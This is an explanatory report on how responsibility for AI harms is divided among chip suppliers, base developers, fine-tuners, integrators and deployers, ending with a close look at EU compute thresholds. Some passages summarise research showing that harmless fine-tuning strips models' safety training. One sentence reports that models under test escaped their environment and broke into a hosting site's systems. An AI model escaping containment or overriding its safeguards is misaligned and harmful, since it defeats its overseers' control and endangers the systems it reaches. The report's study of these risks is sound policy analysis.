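# Who is responsible for AI risk when many firms build one product

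## Who builds an AI product, and what are they responsible for?

Several firms usually contribute to an AI product, such as a chatbot for a bank's customers or a program that writes up doctor's visits. One firm trains a general model, another trains it further for a particular field, and a third adds an interface and sells the result. Chip makers, cloud companies and data providers supply all three. This network is called the AI supply chain, and it often spans several countries. Responsibility along the chain becomes a practical question when a government decides which firms must take precautions against harm, and again when someone has been harmed and wants to know who will pay.

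This way of working is fairly new. As Hopkins, Cen and colleagues (2025) recount in *AI Supply Chains*, a single organisation, often a single researcher, used to build a predictive model from start to finish. Developers then began to share datasets, and later to adapt each other's models. After 2022, large general models made it far cheaper to build on another firm's work than to start afresh. For *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026) searched public documents from November 2022 to October 2026 for dealings between AI organisations. They began with 36 model developers and ended with about 9,700 organisations, or 4,520 after dropping those that were rarely mentioned. The real network is presumably larger, because private deals do not appear in public documents.

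### The parties, in order

One firm is "upstream" of another if it supplies something the other needs for its AI work; the firm that receives it is "downstream". Chip and cloud suppliers are the farthest upstream. Nvidia and AMD design processors, TSMC manufactures them, and companies such as Amazon Web Services and Microsoft Azure rent them out by the hour. These suppliers provide the computing power for training a model and later for running it.

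Data suppliers provide the material a model learns from. Some, like Scale AI, assemble and label datasets for others. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (Hopkins, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) also counts social media sites and other platforms that collect data from their own users.

A base model developer, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Mistral, trains a general model from scratch. Training produces the model's weights, a very large set of numbers that determine how the model responds to any input. The developer can release the weights, which lets anyone who has them run, alter and copy the model on their own machines. Once released, the developer cannot take them back. Or the developer can keep the weights and sell access through an API (application programming interface), which lets a customer's software send requests to the developer's servers and receive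 answers.

A fine-tuner trains an existing model further, usually on a much smaller and more specialised body of data. This changes the model's weights, so the fine-tuner passes on a different model from the one it received. Fine-tuning normally requires the original weights, but some developers sell it as a service in which the customer uploads examples and the developer runs the training and keeps the weights.

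A model hosting site often sits between these firms. The best known is Hugging Face. A hosting site stores weights that others upload and lets people download them, and it may also run the models for a fee. Any rule about makers is hard to apply to it because it distributes models it didn't make. Cen and colleagues don't list hosting as a separate role.

The integrator builds an application on another firm's model and does no training. It writes standing instructions for the model, designs the interface, and may connect the model to a database or outside tools. The simplest such application, an "API wrapper", is little more than some instructions and a web page in front of another firm's API. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) groups many integrators with fine-tuners as "downstream developers", because its definition includes anyone who modifies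 a model by "scaffolding", or building software around it. This grouping is sensible for many purposes, but it obscures the fact that fine-tuners use training compute and integrators do not, which matters a good deal in law.

The last two parties in the chain are the deployer, an organisation that uses the finished system in its own work, and the user, the person who operates it. Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, add a "recipient", who is affected by the system without having had any part in producing those effects, such as a loan applicant whom a bank's system turns down. They use the other two terms differently from this report, with "deployer" meaning the firms in the middle of the chain that adapt a model, and "user" meaning the party that the EU AI Act calls a deployer.

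Actual supply chains are less orderly than this. OpenAI trains models and also runs a chatbot on them. A cloud company may also train models and sell applications. Brown (2023), in *Allocating accountability in AI supply chains*, distinguishes between systems that a firm builds in-house, systems that rely on another firm's API, and systems that a supplier builds or fine-tunes for a customer. One of Brown's examples is a tool that checks lung X-rays for cancer. Its developer buys a voice recognition model from another company so that doctors can dictate comments, and a hospital uses the tool on patients. This product involves two developers, a deployer and a recipient, in addition to the chip suppliers.

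### Three meanings of "responsible"

Arguments about AI harms often go wrong because people use one word for several things. Porter, Ryan and colleagues (2023), in *Unravelling Responsibility for AI*, take up a set of distinctions from the legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart. Three of them do most of the work when several firms build one product: having caused a harm, having a duty to prevent it, and having to pay for it. (Porter and colleagues also treat moral responsibility, which concerns who deserves blame.)

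A firm can be a cause of a harm without being its only or main cause. Porter and colleagues suggest that a firm is a cause if its contribution was a "necessary element of a sufficient set", meaning a set of conditions that together were enough to bring about the harm, but would not have been enough without that contribution. The test is clear, but nearly every firm involved meets it. Even the chip maker does, because there would have been no model without the chips. Causation can rule out some firms, but identifying the ones that matter requires another criterion.

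A regulatory duty requires a firm to act before any harm occurs. The EU AI Act, for instance, obliges those who produce high-risk systems to assess them against its requirements before putting them on sale. A regulator can punish a firm for neglecting this duty even if no harm results.

Liability looks back. It arises only once harm has occurred, and it settles who bears the cost.

Porter and colleagues hold that causation and a legal duty are each necessary for liability, and that neither is sufficient. That is right for negligence, where the injured party has to show that the other side owed a duty of care, broke it, and so caused the harm. It seems too strong as a general rule, because an employer can be liable for a wrong that an employee committed. *What's my role?* (2024) points out that such vicarious responsibility does not depend on having contributed to the harm. Lawmakers can therefore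 make a firm pay because it is well placed to pay, or to put pressure on the other firms, without requiring proof that it did something wrong.

Different senses of responsibility can apply to different parties, as a 2018 death in Arizona shows. One of Uber's self-driving test cars killed Elaine Herzberg. The safety driver was certainly negligent, but investigators also documented serious engineering failures, so the crash had several causes. Yet prosecutors did not charge the Uber unit that ran the tests, and only the driver was held criminally liable. Porter and colleagues use the term "liability sink" for a person in this position, who is nearest to the accident and easiest to pursue. A small firm at the end of an AI supply chain could find itself in a similar position, although paying damages is different from criminal punishment.

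### The problem of many hands

In *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980), the political theorist Dennis Thompson used the term "the problem of many hands" for cases where many people contribute to an outcome and no one is clearly answerable for it. He was writing about government, where many officials contribute to decisions in many ways, so it is hard to hold any one of them responsible for the result.

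*Designing Responsibility* (Thompson, 2017) examines an excuse that is common when many people contribute to an outcome, "If I hadn't done it, someone else would have." This is often true in a large organisation, but if it excuses one person, it excuses everyone. Thompson therefore adjusts the causal test so that an act counts as a cause if it would have been necessary for the outcome had no other sufficient act been present. An AI developer could similarly argue that its customers would have downloaded a rival's model, and the same reply defeats that argument. Thompson also advises describing the outcome narrowly, because investigators may be unable to determine who caused an oil spill but still able to determine who skipped the usual precautions when drilling the well.

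Even so, Thompson concedes that the damage can be larger than all the individuals' fair shares of the blame combined.

Software made it harder to assign responsibility among many contributors well before the present AI boom. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022) revisits a 1996 analysis by Helen Nissenbaum, a co-author of the paper, which found this problem of "many hands" at four levels. Within a company, no one person makes all the decisions. Separate teams write separate modules and borrow others from outside. The finished program depends on other programs, and all of it runs on hardware that may be faulty. With machine learning, a firm that builds on a pre-trained model also takes in a component that many people have already helped build.

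Firms' contributions to an AI model are harder to separate than the parts of a car. A mechanic can take out the brakes and test them, but fine-tuning changes the same weights that were set in the original training, and the finished model has no label showing which firm's work produced which behaviour. Hopkins, Cen and colleagues compare the result to a blended soup rather than Lego bricks. A product can also be risky without a faulty part. Reed and colleagues note that a risk may come from the way two firms' technologies interact, and appear only when the system is in use.

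Some firms that contribute to an AI product may not fit the categories regulators use. AI agents, which carry out tasks by operating other software, depend on tools that outside firms write and maintain. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) finds that these firms are neither model providers nor system providers under the EU AI Act. According to *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (2025), working out who modified what will make lawsuits longer and more expensive for the injured party.

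Cooper and colleagues think that tracing a harm back through pre-trained components is a technical challenge that people can address. That is plausible, at least in part, because if the original model still exists, an investigator can give it the same request and see whether it fails in the same way. Nguyen, Späthe and colleagues (2026) are much more pessimistic. In *No One to Blame*, they argue that some arrangements of firms, systems and institutions make accountability unachievable, however hard people try, although it can become possible if the arrangement itself changes. A law that names the responsible firm in advance would be one such change. They drew up 20 diagnostic questions from 15 papers and 27 interviews with AI professionals. When they applied the questions to OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, they detected 17 of the 20 conditions that the questions test for. This is good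 evidence of what scholars and practitioners see as the obstacles, but it does not measure how often injured people get no redress.

### Measuring each firm's share of the training

To divide anything among the firms, it helps to have a quantity. The one that regulators have seized on is training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) spent on training a model. For language models there is a handy estimate:

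C = 6 × N × D

Here C is the training compute, N is the number of parameters (the numbers that training adjusts, mostly the weights), and D is the number of tokens, or pieces of text, that the model trains on. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. Making a prediction takes about 2, one multiplication and one addition, and working out how to correct the parameters takes about 4 more. The formula leaves out some smaller amounts of computation. For models that use only some of their parameters on each token, N should be the number in use.

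The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) rest on the same idea. Sayssa (2025), in *Training compute*, quotes their statement that compute is typically proportional to parameters multiplied by training examples. Under the annex, firms may estimate compute in this way from the model's design, or from the number of chips and how heavily they used them, with an error of up to 30%. But compute measures the effort put into a model, which is only a loose guide to how dangerous the model is. Williams and colleagues warn that if a developer trains its model to refuse advice on obtaining chemical weapons, a downstream developer could override that training.

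### Base, Tuner and App

Three hypothetical firms illustrate the difficulties. Base, in a country without AI rules, trains a model with 200 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens. The formula 6 × parameters × tokens gives 6 × (2 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP for this training. Tuner, in a second country, takes Base's weights and trains the model on 4 trillion more tokens. App, in the EU, builds and sells a product based on Tuner's version.

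| Firm | Location | Work | Training tokens | Training compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | Country without AI rules | Trains the model from scratch | 15 trillion | 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP |
| Tuner | Second country | Trains Base's model further | 4 trillion | 4.8 × 10^24 FLOP |
| App | EU | Adds instructions and an interface | None | None |

A customer of App relies on the product and loses €10 million. At first, nobody can tell whether the fault lies in Base's training, Tuner's training, App's instructions, or some combination.

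Before the loss occurs, a regulator who examines the firms one at a time may find none it can regulate. Base is outside the territory where the rules apply, and other developers could move there too, which economists call leakage. Tuner used about 27% as much training compute as Base, and some EU duties start only above a set amount of compute, which Tuner may not reach. App has done no training. Each firm may therefore have legally avoided the rules, even though the product sold in the EU took 2.28 × 10^25 FLOP to train.

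After the loss, a second problem is that each firm can deny responsibility. App can say that it only wrote instructions for a model it did not make. Tuner can blame the model it started from, and Base can reply that Tuner changed that model and that Base never dealt with App's customer. All of this may be true, in which case the customer bears the €10 million loss despite having no part in building the product. Solving one problem would not solve the other, because a firm can carry out every regulatory duty and still supply a model that fails, and a court can order payment from a firm that no regulator supervised.

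Philosophers have noticed the same two problems. *Moral distance, AI, and the ethics of care* describes a backward-looking version of the problem of many hands, in which something has gone wrong and nobody knows who is responsible, and a forward-looking version, in which people need to act together to get something done. One of its examples is global warming. Climate policymakers have developed methods such as charges on imports, because factories can move to countries with laxer rules, and formulas for dividing one total among many parties, because producers and consumers all contribute to emissions. These methods are worth trying on AI, even though harm from AI has no common unit like the tonne of carbon dioxide.

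## What can each firm in the chain know and control?

It seems unfair to blame a firm for a harm it could neither foresee nor prevent, and negligence law largely reflects this view. Reed and colleagues draw on an argument by the legal scholars Henry Fraser and Nicolas Suzor that accountability makes sense only where one party both knows of a risk and can control it. In an AI supply chain, one firm may know about a risk that another firm controls. A fair amount of evidence now exists on the extent of this separation.

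### Who depends on whom

The broadest picture of the supply chain comes from a map that Cen and colleagues published in November 2026. They searched Google month by month for the names of large model developers alongside words such as "partnership" or "investment". They then used a language model to extract from the more than 13,000 resulting documents which organisations dealt with each other and how. After merging repeated reports and dropping organisations that came up too rarely, they had 37,472 ties. They tried to check 50 records against the original documents. Forty-five were correct, one had a wrong detail, and they could not check the other four.

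Google, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic have the most ties with other companies, and the best-connected 10% of companies account for about 80% of all ties. Cen and colleagues also calculate the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, a standard measure of market concentration, by adding up the squares of each company's share of the total. Dividing 1 by the index gives the number of equal-sized companies that would be just as concentrated. The 740 companies in chips and computing power are as concentrated as 18 equal-sized ones would be, and the 1,204 in models are as concentrated as 28.

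These figures count reported dealings, not sales, and the search began with model developers, so companies close to them were bound to look important. Cen and colleagues expect that revenue figures would show even more concentration. Their conclusion that concentration is rising has weaker support. The share of the top 10% has gone up since the end of 2023, but the equivalent number of equal-sized companies has also trended upwards, which suggests that concentration is falling. Still, as people who follow the industry would expect, thousands of products depend on a few suppliers, so a precaution or mistake by any one of them will affect a great many users.

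### What passes down a model family

People who upload a modified model to Hugging Face, the hosting site, often name the model they started from. The site listed 3,265,679 models on 23 November 2026, according to *Spanner* (2026), which proposes a way to trace a model's ancestry from its weights. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) studied the 1.86 million models on the site the year before and drew family trees from the parent models that uploaders named. The tree of IBM's Granite 3.1 contains 147 models across five generations. IBM's model had 18 direct descendants, of which five were fine-tuned and 13 were compressed copies. Only two of the 18 had descendants of their own.

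About 15% of 320,065 links between a parent model and its child involved a change of licence, usually from stricter terms to looser ones. Google's licence for its Gemma models, for example, bans certain uses and requires anyone who passes the model on to include the agreement. Developers who replaced this licence most often chose Apache-2.0 or MIT, neither of which has such conditions. A firm that reads only the new model's licence label would not know that Google had set any limits.

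The same thing happens when a model goes into an application. *From Hugging Face to GitHub* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2025) followed models into open-source software and found that developers dropped restrictive clauses in 35.5% of cases. Leading organisations are careless too. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026) examined 462 items that 15 of them had labelled as permissively licensed, and only seven came with both the licence text and a copyright notice.

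Documentation gets shorter too. A model card describes a model's training, performance, intended uses and risks. About two thirds of the models that Laufer and colleagues studied had one. Where parent and child both did, the parent's card was on average about twice as long, and about 30% of derivative models had cards labelled as automatically generated. Length is a crude measure, since a fine-tuner may reasonably expect readers to consult the parent's card, but parents' cards are increasingly uninformative about training data. In *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025), Longpre, Akiki and colleagues had annotators examine the most downloaded models on the site. Models with disclosed and available training data received 79.3% of downloads up to 2022 but about 39% in 2025. Only 7.1% of all models list their training datasets in the site's own data fields, according to another study cited in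 *Don't Trust the Label* (2026).

Longpre and colleagues also describe new intermediaries who compress and repackage other developers' models to run on ordinary machines. Three such groups accounted for over 22% of recent downloads. Many people therefore get a model from someone who did not train it or adapt it to a particular purpose.

There is limited evidence that flaws spread down these families as easily as models do. *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* (2026) flagged 16,977 models on Hugging Face as vulnerable. Of these, 3,765 named a parent, but only 57 of those had a parent that was also flagged. Separately, 136 of the flagged models had fine-tuned descendants, 419 in total. These counts leave out undeclared parents, so the true numbers are probably higher. Still, a fine-tuner who finds a fault in its model can't assume that it came from upstream.

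### The accountability horizon

*Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains* (Cobbe, Veale and Singh, 2023) calls the limit on how much of the chain a firm can see its "accountability horizon". A firm usually knows its direct suppliers and customers, but little about anyone beyond them. One record in the data of Cen and colleagues shows ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, using OpenAI's models through a Microsoft licence. OpenAI's direct customer is Microsoft, so OpenAI may know little about what ByteDance does with the models.

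Hopkins and colleagues formalize this idea by treating the chain as a network in which each firm knows about everything within m steps upstream of it but can't see dealings between suppliers farther away. For App, the hypothetical company that builds on Tuner's version of Base's model, m might be 1. Tuner may miss things too. It might buy a dataset without knowing that someone compiled it from material Base had already used in training. The finished model may then be overconfident on that material, and Tuner would have no reason to test for it.

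Several firms in a chain may each give the model their own standing instructions, known as a system prompt. *Position is Power* (2025) points out that each firm can see only its own instructions, although the model responds to all of them together.

*Dislocated Accountabilities in the AI Supply Chain* (Widder and Nafus, 2022) draws on interviews with 27 AI engineers about guidelines for responsible AI. The engineers often felt that the questions in the guidelines were not theirs to answer, or that they had no power to act on them. In a summary for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, Widder and Nafus attribute much of this to modularity, the practice of building software from standard components so that nobody needs to understand how every piece works. An engineer who uses a component without knowing how it works can't easily tell whether the data behind it was biased, and the engineer who made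 it can't tell where it will be used. The sample is too small to show how common these views are, and the interviews took place before ChatGPT was released, but they suggest that how far engineers can see along the chain affects what they feel responsible for as well as what they know.

Some of this ignorance is avoidable. Reed and colleagues think that firms keep their knowledge of risks to themselves mostly because of commercial confidentiality. A contract or a law can override that confidentiality, and courts can order firms to disclose evidence once there is a lawsuit. Other gaps would remain even if every firm were candid. A base developer knows its model's weaknesses but can't know everything the model will eventually be used for. The organisation that uses the product knows its own purposes, but it may not know about those weaknesses. Williams and colleagues add that a base developer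 is unlikely to predict the risks of every possible modification, and that a fine-tuner may lack the access it needs to assess its own modification.

### How explanations degrade

Firms can try to learn about parts of the chain they can't see by passing information along it. The first case study in *AI Supply Chains* tests how well this works for explanations of why a model gave a particular answer. Hopkins and colleagues imagine a hiring tool that relies on other firms' models to process CVs and letters of recommendation. The employer has to explain its decisions to applicants but can't look inside its suppliers' models, so it combines the suppliers' explanations with its own. Each explanation approximates how much the output would change if each input changed slightly, so it contains some error.

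For a simple chain of d models, in which each one feeds the next, they show that the expected error in the final explanation is at most

c^(d−1) × E + k × (1 + c + c² + … + c^(d−2))

where E is the error in the explanation from the model farthest upstream, and c and k are constants that depend partly on how noisy the explanations are. If c is greater than 1, this limit grows exponentially as the chain gets longer. Take c = 2, k = 1 and E = 1, purely for illustration. The limit is 1 for a single model, 3 for a chain of two and 7 for a chain of three.

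Hopkins and colleagues then simulated chains of small neural networks on artificial data, and compared the combined explanation with one they calculated with full access to every model. The two explanations agreed less when the chain was longer and when each model had more suppliers. A rejected applicant who followed the combined explanation would have to change more about themselves to get a different decision than if they had followed the accurate one.

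These were toy models, and the result does not directly cover fine-tuning, where one firm alters another's model instead of feeding it data. The employer could also get round the problem by sending each supplier's model hundreds or thousands of slightly different requests and working out its own explanation. Hopkins and colleagues assume that cost would usually stop firms from doing this. If they are right, what the employer can know depends partly on how much it is willing to spend, which weakens "we couldn't have known" as an excuse.

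### What a fine-tuner inherits

Knowing about a problem is of limited use to a firm that can't fix it. The second case study in *AI Supply Chains* concerns how far a fine-tuner can escape choices that the base developer made. The example is fairness, in the technical sense that a model's output should not depend on some sensitive attribute, such as a job applicant's sex. Suppose the base developer trains its model to ignore one attribute, and the fine-tuner wants its own version to ignore a different one. Hopkins and colleagues show that the size of the numbers the fine-tuner sets, written ‖r‖, has to fall between two limits:

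(v / p) × A ≤ ‖r‖ ≤ n × B

Here p measures how strongly the base model's output depends on the first attribute, and v measures the same for the fine-tuned model. The fine-tuned model's dependence on the second attribute is n, and A and B stand for other features of the models. A fine-tuner can undo the base developer's fairness constraint, but this increases v, which raises the lower limit. The fine-tuner also wants to reduce n, which lowers the upper limit. As the gap between the limits shrinks, the fine-tuner has to give up some accuracy or some of its own fairness goal.

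To test this, they trained more than 10,000 image classifiers to tell land birds from water birds without relying on the picture's background. Applying a fairness rule more strictly to the base model worsened the combinations of accuracy and fairness that fine-tuning could achieve. The base model's rule made more difference than the fine-tuner's. They don't conclude that upstream developers should avoid fairness rules, since any design choice, including ignoring fairness, could have similar effects. Their fine-tuning also changed only the last layer of the network. A firm with a model's full weights can change much more, so the experiment probably overstates how much a base developer's choices limit that firm.

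### Fine-tuning weakens safeguards

A base developer usually trains its model to refuse dangerous requests. Fine-tuning can compromise that training even when the fine-tuner means no harm, as Xiangyu Qi and colleagues reported in 2023. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) cites their work and several later studies for the finding that as few as 100 harmless examples can badly weaken a model's safeguards. A filter that looks for harmful content will let these examples through because they contain nothing objectionable.

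Recent work extends the finding to other kinds of model. *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026) fine-tuned three models that take spoken input, using harmless recordings. The success rate of attempts to get harmful answers rose from below 10% to as high as 87%. The highest rate came from recordings that the researchers had specially selected, so an ordinary fine-tuner would probably do less damage. Damage is also harder to repair than to cause. In an example from *Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents* (2026), an AI judge gave a fine-tuned model's answer a misalignment score of 95, and further training on harmless material lowered the score only to 55.

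Available AI models differ widely in how often they give unsafe answers. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) tested nine models on two standard sets of harmful requests. Three large commercial models, reached through an API, gave unsafe answers 2.5% to 5.5% of the time. For three small open models without special training in reasoning, the range was 5.7% to 21.8%. Two small models with such training gave unsafe answers to more than half the requests. The ninth model left too many requests unanswered for a fair comparison. Reasoning training is only one of several possible causes of the gap, because the paper compared different models of different sizes, not the same model before and after that training.

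A firm that picks up someone else's fine-tuned model has to decide whether to use it, reject it or try to patch it. *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026) notes that the firm often has only an incomplete account of how the supplier made the model. The obvious response is for the firm to run its own tests, and any integrator can run at least some.

Upstream choices persist in the evidence on fairness and wear away in the evidence on safeguards. These findings are consistent because a base developer's choice can go on affecting a model without producing the result the developer wanted. Good work upstream therefore does not guarantee a safe product, and a fine-tuner who runs no safety tests after training is taking a known risk, one that has been hard to call unforeseeable since 2023.

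### Can developers make safeguards last?

If safeguards could survive fine-tuning, a base developer would keep some control over a model after releasing it. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) sorts the approaches researchers have tried by the stage at which they apply, from choosing the training data to monitoring after release. One is to remove dangerous material from the training data, so that the model has little dangerous knowledge to uncover. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) argues that this makes models harder to tamper with. But it is unclear how well its results carry over to the most capable models, because its test models were weaker than other open models of similar size. Even the unfiltered one answered only 53% of a set of biology questions correctly, against 67% for one rival.

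Developers have begun to use such methods. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, OpenAI applied some of them to its gpt-oss models and reported that even versions fine-tuned for misuse stayed below its thresholds for high capability. The report still describes the methods' effect against real attackers as uncertain. Much of the problem is measurement. *TamperBench* (2026) notes that studies of tamper resistance use different attacks and metrics, which makes their results hard to compare, and it applies a common test to 21 open-weight models. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) calls safeguards built into the model promising but "early-stage". For now, a developer that releases a model's weights should expect that someone will be able to remove its safeguards.

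### Released weights and API access

How a developer distributes its model therefore affects its control more than almost anything else it does. A developer that sells access through an API can look for signs of misuse, block a request, suspend a customer, correct the model or withdraw it. If it sells fine-tuning as a service, it can also inspect the customer's training data and test the resulting model. In *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents* (2025), an AI auditor performs both of these checks.

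*The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) explains that once people have downloaded a model's weights, the developer can no longer decide who has access or filter the model's inputs and outputs. Some developers ask people to accept conditions or identify themselves before downloading, as Meta does for its Llama models. Meta then knows who downloaded a copy, but it can't see what they do with it or take it back. A developer that finds a serious flaw can publish a corrected version but can't make people switch to it.

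A developer that provides access through an API sees requests and answers but often not the setting in which someone uses them, and training data that looks harmless can still do damage. Users sometimes get around the safeguards of closed models too. Keeping a model in-house does not guarantee control over it either. News reports that Cen and colleagues collected describe how, in July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing escaped from their test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems.

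The developer can also break its customers' products by updating the base model, and Hopkins and colleagues point out that a downstream firm may be unable to reverse the effects except by changing supplier. A firm that holds a copy of the weights can keep using the old version. So an integrator that relies on an API has a fair complaint if its product fails the day after an unannounced update, but a firm running its own copy does not.

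Deployers know best how their organisation uses a product, but they have less control over it when the product is an agent. In Reed and colleagues' account, the organisation still sets the goal, but the system chooses the means. They would still hold the regulated organisation primarily responsible, but would take more account of what developers and integrators knew and could have prevented. Microsoft, which sells AI to such organisations, funded their project.

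### What each party can know, change and stop

The table gives each party's usual position. Contracts can improve it, for instance by giving a fine-tuner access to the base developer's test results.

| Party | Can usually know | Can change | Can stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip maker | Who buys its chips | Future chips | Future sales, but not the use of chips already sold |
| Cloud company | Who rents its machines, and how many | Its terms of service | A customer's access to its machines |
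| Data supplier | Where its data came from | Later versions of the data | Future sales, but not training that has already happened |
| Base developer with an API | The model's training and test results, and the requests it receives | The model and its filters, at any time | Access for one customer or for all |
| Base developer that releases weights | The model's training and test results, but little about later use | Future versions only | Nothing that people have already downloaded |
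| Hosting site | Declared parents, licences and download counts | Its rules for uploads and labels | Further downloads from its own site |
| Fine-tuner | Its own data and tests, and what the base developer discloses | The model's behaviour, including its safeguards, sometimes by accident | Supply of its own version, unless it has released the weights |
| Integrator | Its own instructions and tools, and how the product performs in tests | Instructions, filters, interface and choice of model | Its own product |
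| Deployer | The purpose, the setting and the people affected | Staff procedures and how far it relies on the system | Its own use of the product |
| Recipient | The outcome, but not always that AI played a part | Usually nothing | Usually nothing, short of a complaint or a lawsuit |

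## How do compute thresholds decide who has duties?

A regulator that wants firms to take precautions has to specify which firms in advance, usually before it knows much about any particular model. The EU, California and New York all start with a compute threshold, an amount of training compute above which extra legal duties apply to a model or its developer.

### Why lawmakers chose compute

Compute thresholds are useful mainly because a developer knows roughly how much compute it will use before training begins. A large training run needs many chips, which someone has to reserve in advance, so the developer can work out the total from its own plans. By contrast, no one can test a model's abilities until the model exists. Compute also gives the regulator a single number that doesn't depend on a choice of test questions.

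Compute is also a rough indicator of capability. If two developers train models with similar methods and data, the one that uses more compute will usually get the more capable model.

Compute alone does not determine how capable or dangerous a model is, because methods and data also matter. Developers can match an older model with less compute by using better techniques, including distillation, which trains a model on a stronger one's outputs. A small model built for biology may also be more dangerous than a large chatbot. Governor Gavin Newsom raised a similar objection in September 2024 when he vetoed SB 1047, an earlier California bill, arguing that a law aimed at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) call compute an "imperfect proxy"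 for generality and capabilities, but the most suitable approach at present.

Defenders of thresholds reply that compute is only a first filter for finding developers that deserve a closer look. That is a good reply where regulators go on to examine individual models. In the EU, a developer above the threshold can argue that its model does not belong in that category, and the Commission can add a model that falls below it. California's regulators have no such power, so a dangerous model trained with half the threshold amount of compute stays outside the state's law until the legislature changes the threshold.

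### The EU's two thresholds

The AI Act defines a general-purpose model as one that shows "significant generality" and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. Small firms would struggle to apply that test, so the Commission added a numerical one. It treats a model as general-purpose if training took more than 10^23 FLOP and the model can generate text or speech, or turn text into images or video. Models with about a billion parameters and a large amount of training data typically take about this much compute to train. The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not* cites the research group Epoch AI, which counted at least 201 models above this threshold and another 126 that might be.

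The criterion is indicative, so a model's actual abilities can outweigh it. In one of the Commission's examples, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP is not general-purpose because it can only transcribe speech. A model below the compute threshold can still count as general-purpose if it is unusually versatile.

The duties apply to the provider, which develops the model, or has someone else develop it, and places it on the market under its own name. According to the European Commission's questions and answers, the provider must keep technical documentation for the authorities, give information to firms that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy, and publish a summary of the training content. Providers of free and open-source models can be exempt from the first two duties, but they must still adopt the copyright policy and publish the summary.

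At 10^25 FLOP, the Act also presumes that the model's capabilities match those of the most advanced models, which makes it a systemic-risk model. The provider must then test the model, including by trying to make it misbehave, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and its hardware against attack. The open-source exemption no longer applies.

Developers have to estimate their compute before the main training run starts. A developer that expects to cross 10^25 must notify the Commission within two weeks of knowing this, and one that expects to stay below must keep tracking its total. A provider can contest the presumption, but it bears the burden of proof, and its duties continue while the Commission considers its arguments. Its best argument is that the model is no longer among the "most advanced", a standard that changes as the field advances. The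 Commission also considers how far the model's compute exceeds the threshold.

The Commission will not accept the argument that safeguards have made a capable model safe. Its position seems right, because fine-tuning can easily weaken safeguards.

The provider of a model below 10^25 can still have the extra duties. The Commission can designate a model whose capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced ones, on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel. The duties then start when the Commission informs the provider of its decision, and the provider has to wait six months before asking for a reassessment.

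### What counts as training compute

A compute threshold is of little use without a rule for which compute to count. As a general principle, the Commission says developers should count all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities before deployment, and it then lists particular cases.

| Counts towards the EU total | Does not count |
|---|---|
| Compute that directly updates the model's weights, including the provider's own later fine-tuning | Evaluations and red-teaming (attempts to make the model misbehave) |
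| Generating synthetic training data that is not public, including samples the developer discards | Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible |
| Training the models whose weights the developer merges or starts from | Training the teacher model in distillation |
| | Training auxiliary models, such as those that score answers during training |
| | Research and failed experiments that only teach the staff something |

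Under the rule on discarded samples, a developer that generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10 has to count the compute for all 100, because it needed the full set to find those 10. The Commission leaves out public synthetic data because a developer may be unable to tell it apart from everything else on the internet.

A developer uses this full list to work out whether its model is a systemic-risk model. For models below that level, the Commission counts only compute that directly contributes to updating the weights.

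Leaving out the teacher model makes a large difference. Suppose someone uses Base's 200-billion-parameter model to write 1 trillion tokens of private training data, and trains a 20-billion-parameter model on it. Generating text takes about 2 FLOP per parameter per token, and training about 6, so the sum is:

(2 × 2 × 10^11 × 10^12) + (6 × 2 × 10^10 × 10^12) = 5.2 × 10^23 FLOP

Most of the compute counted for the new model comes from generating the data. The count excludes the 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP that Base used to train the teacher, so the new model comes out at about a twentieth of the systemic-risk threshold. This exclusion is hard to square with the general principle, since the teacher's training plainly contributes to what the student can do. The Commission presumably also considered that the student's developer often does not know how much compute was used to train the teacher.

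Developers that estimate compute from their hardware multiply the number of chips, the seconds of use, each chip's peak speed and the average share of that speed achieved. In one of the Commission's examples, training took 370,000 chip-hours on Nvidia's H100, which has a peak speed of 989 trillion operations a second. At half that speed, the total is about 6.6 × 10^23 FLOP. The permitted error is 30%, so a developer that reports 9 × 10^24 FLOP in good faith may have used 1.17 × 10^25, which is above the threshold of 10^25.

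### The one-third rule for fine-tuners

When a provider trains its own model further, or pays another firm to do so on its behalf, the Commission regards the result as the same model and adds the compute to the same total. An independent fine-tuner, or "downstream modifier", is in a different position. The Act does not settle when such a firm becomes the provider of the modified model. The Commission's answer is that it does so only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, and it offers a numerical criterion for this:

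compute used for the modification > 1/3 × training compute of the original model

If a fine-tuner cannot be expected to know the original model's training compute and cannot estimate it, the Commission uses a third of the relevant threshold instead. A fine-tuner of a systemic-risk model then becomes a provider if the fine-tuning uses more than a third of 10^25 FLOP, or about 3.3 × 10^24. For any other general-purpose model, the cutoff is a third of 10^23 FLOP, or about 3.3 × 10^22.

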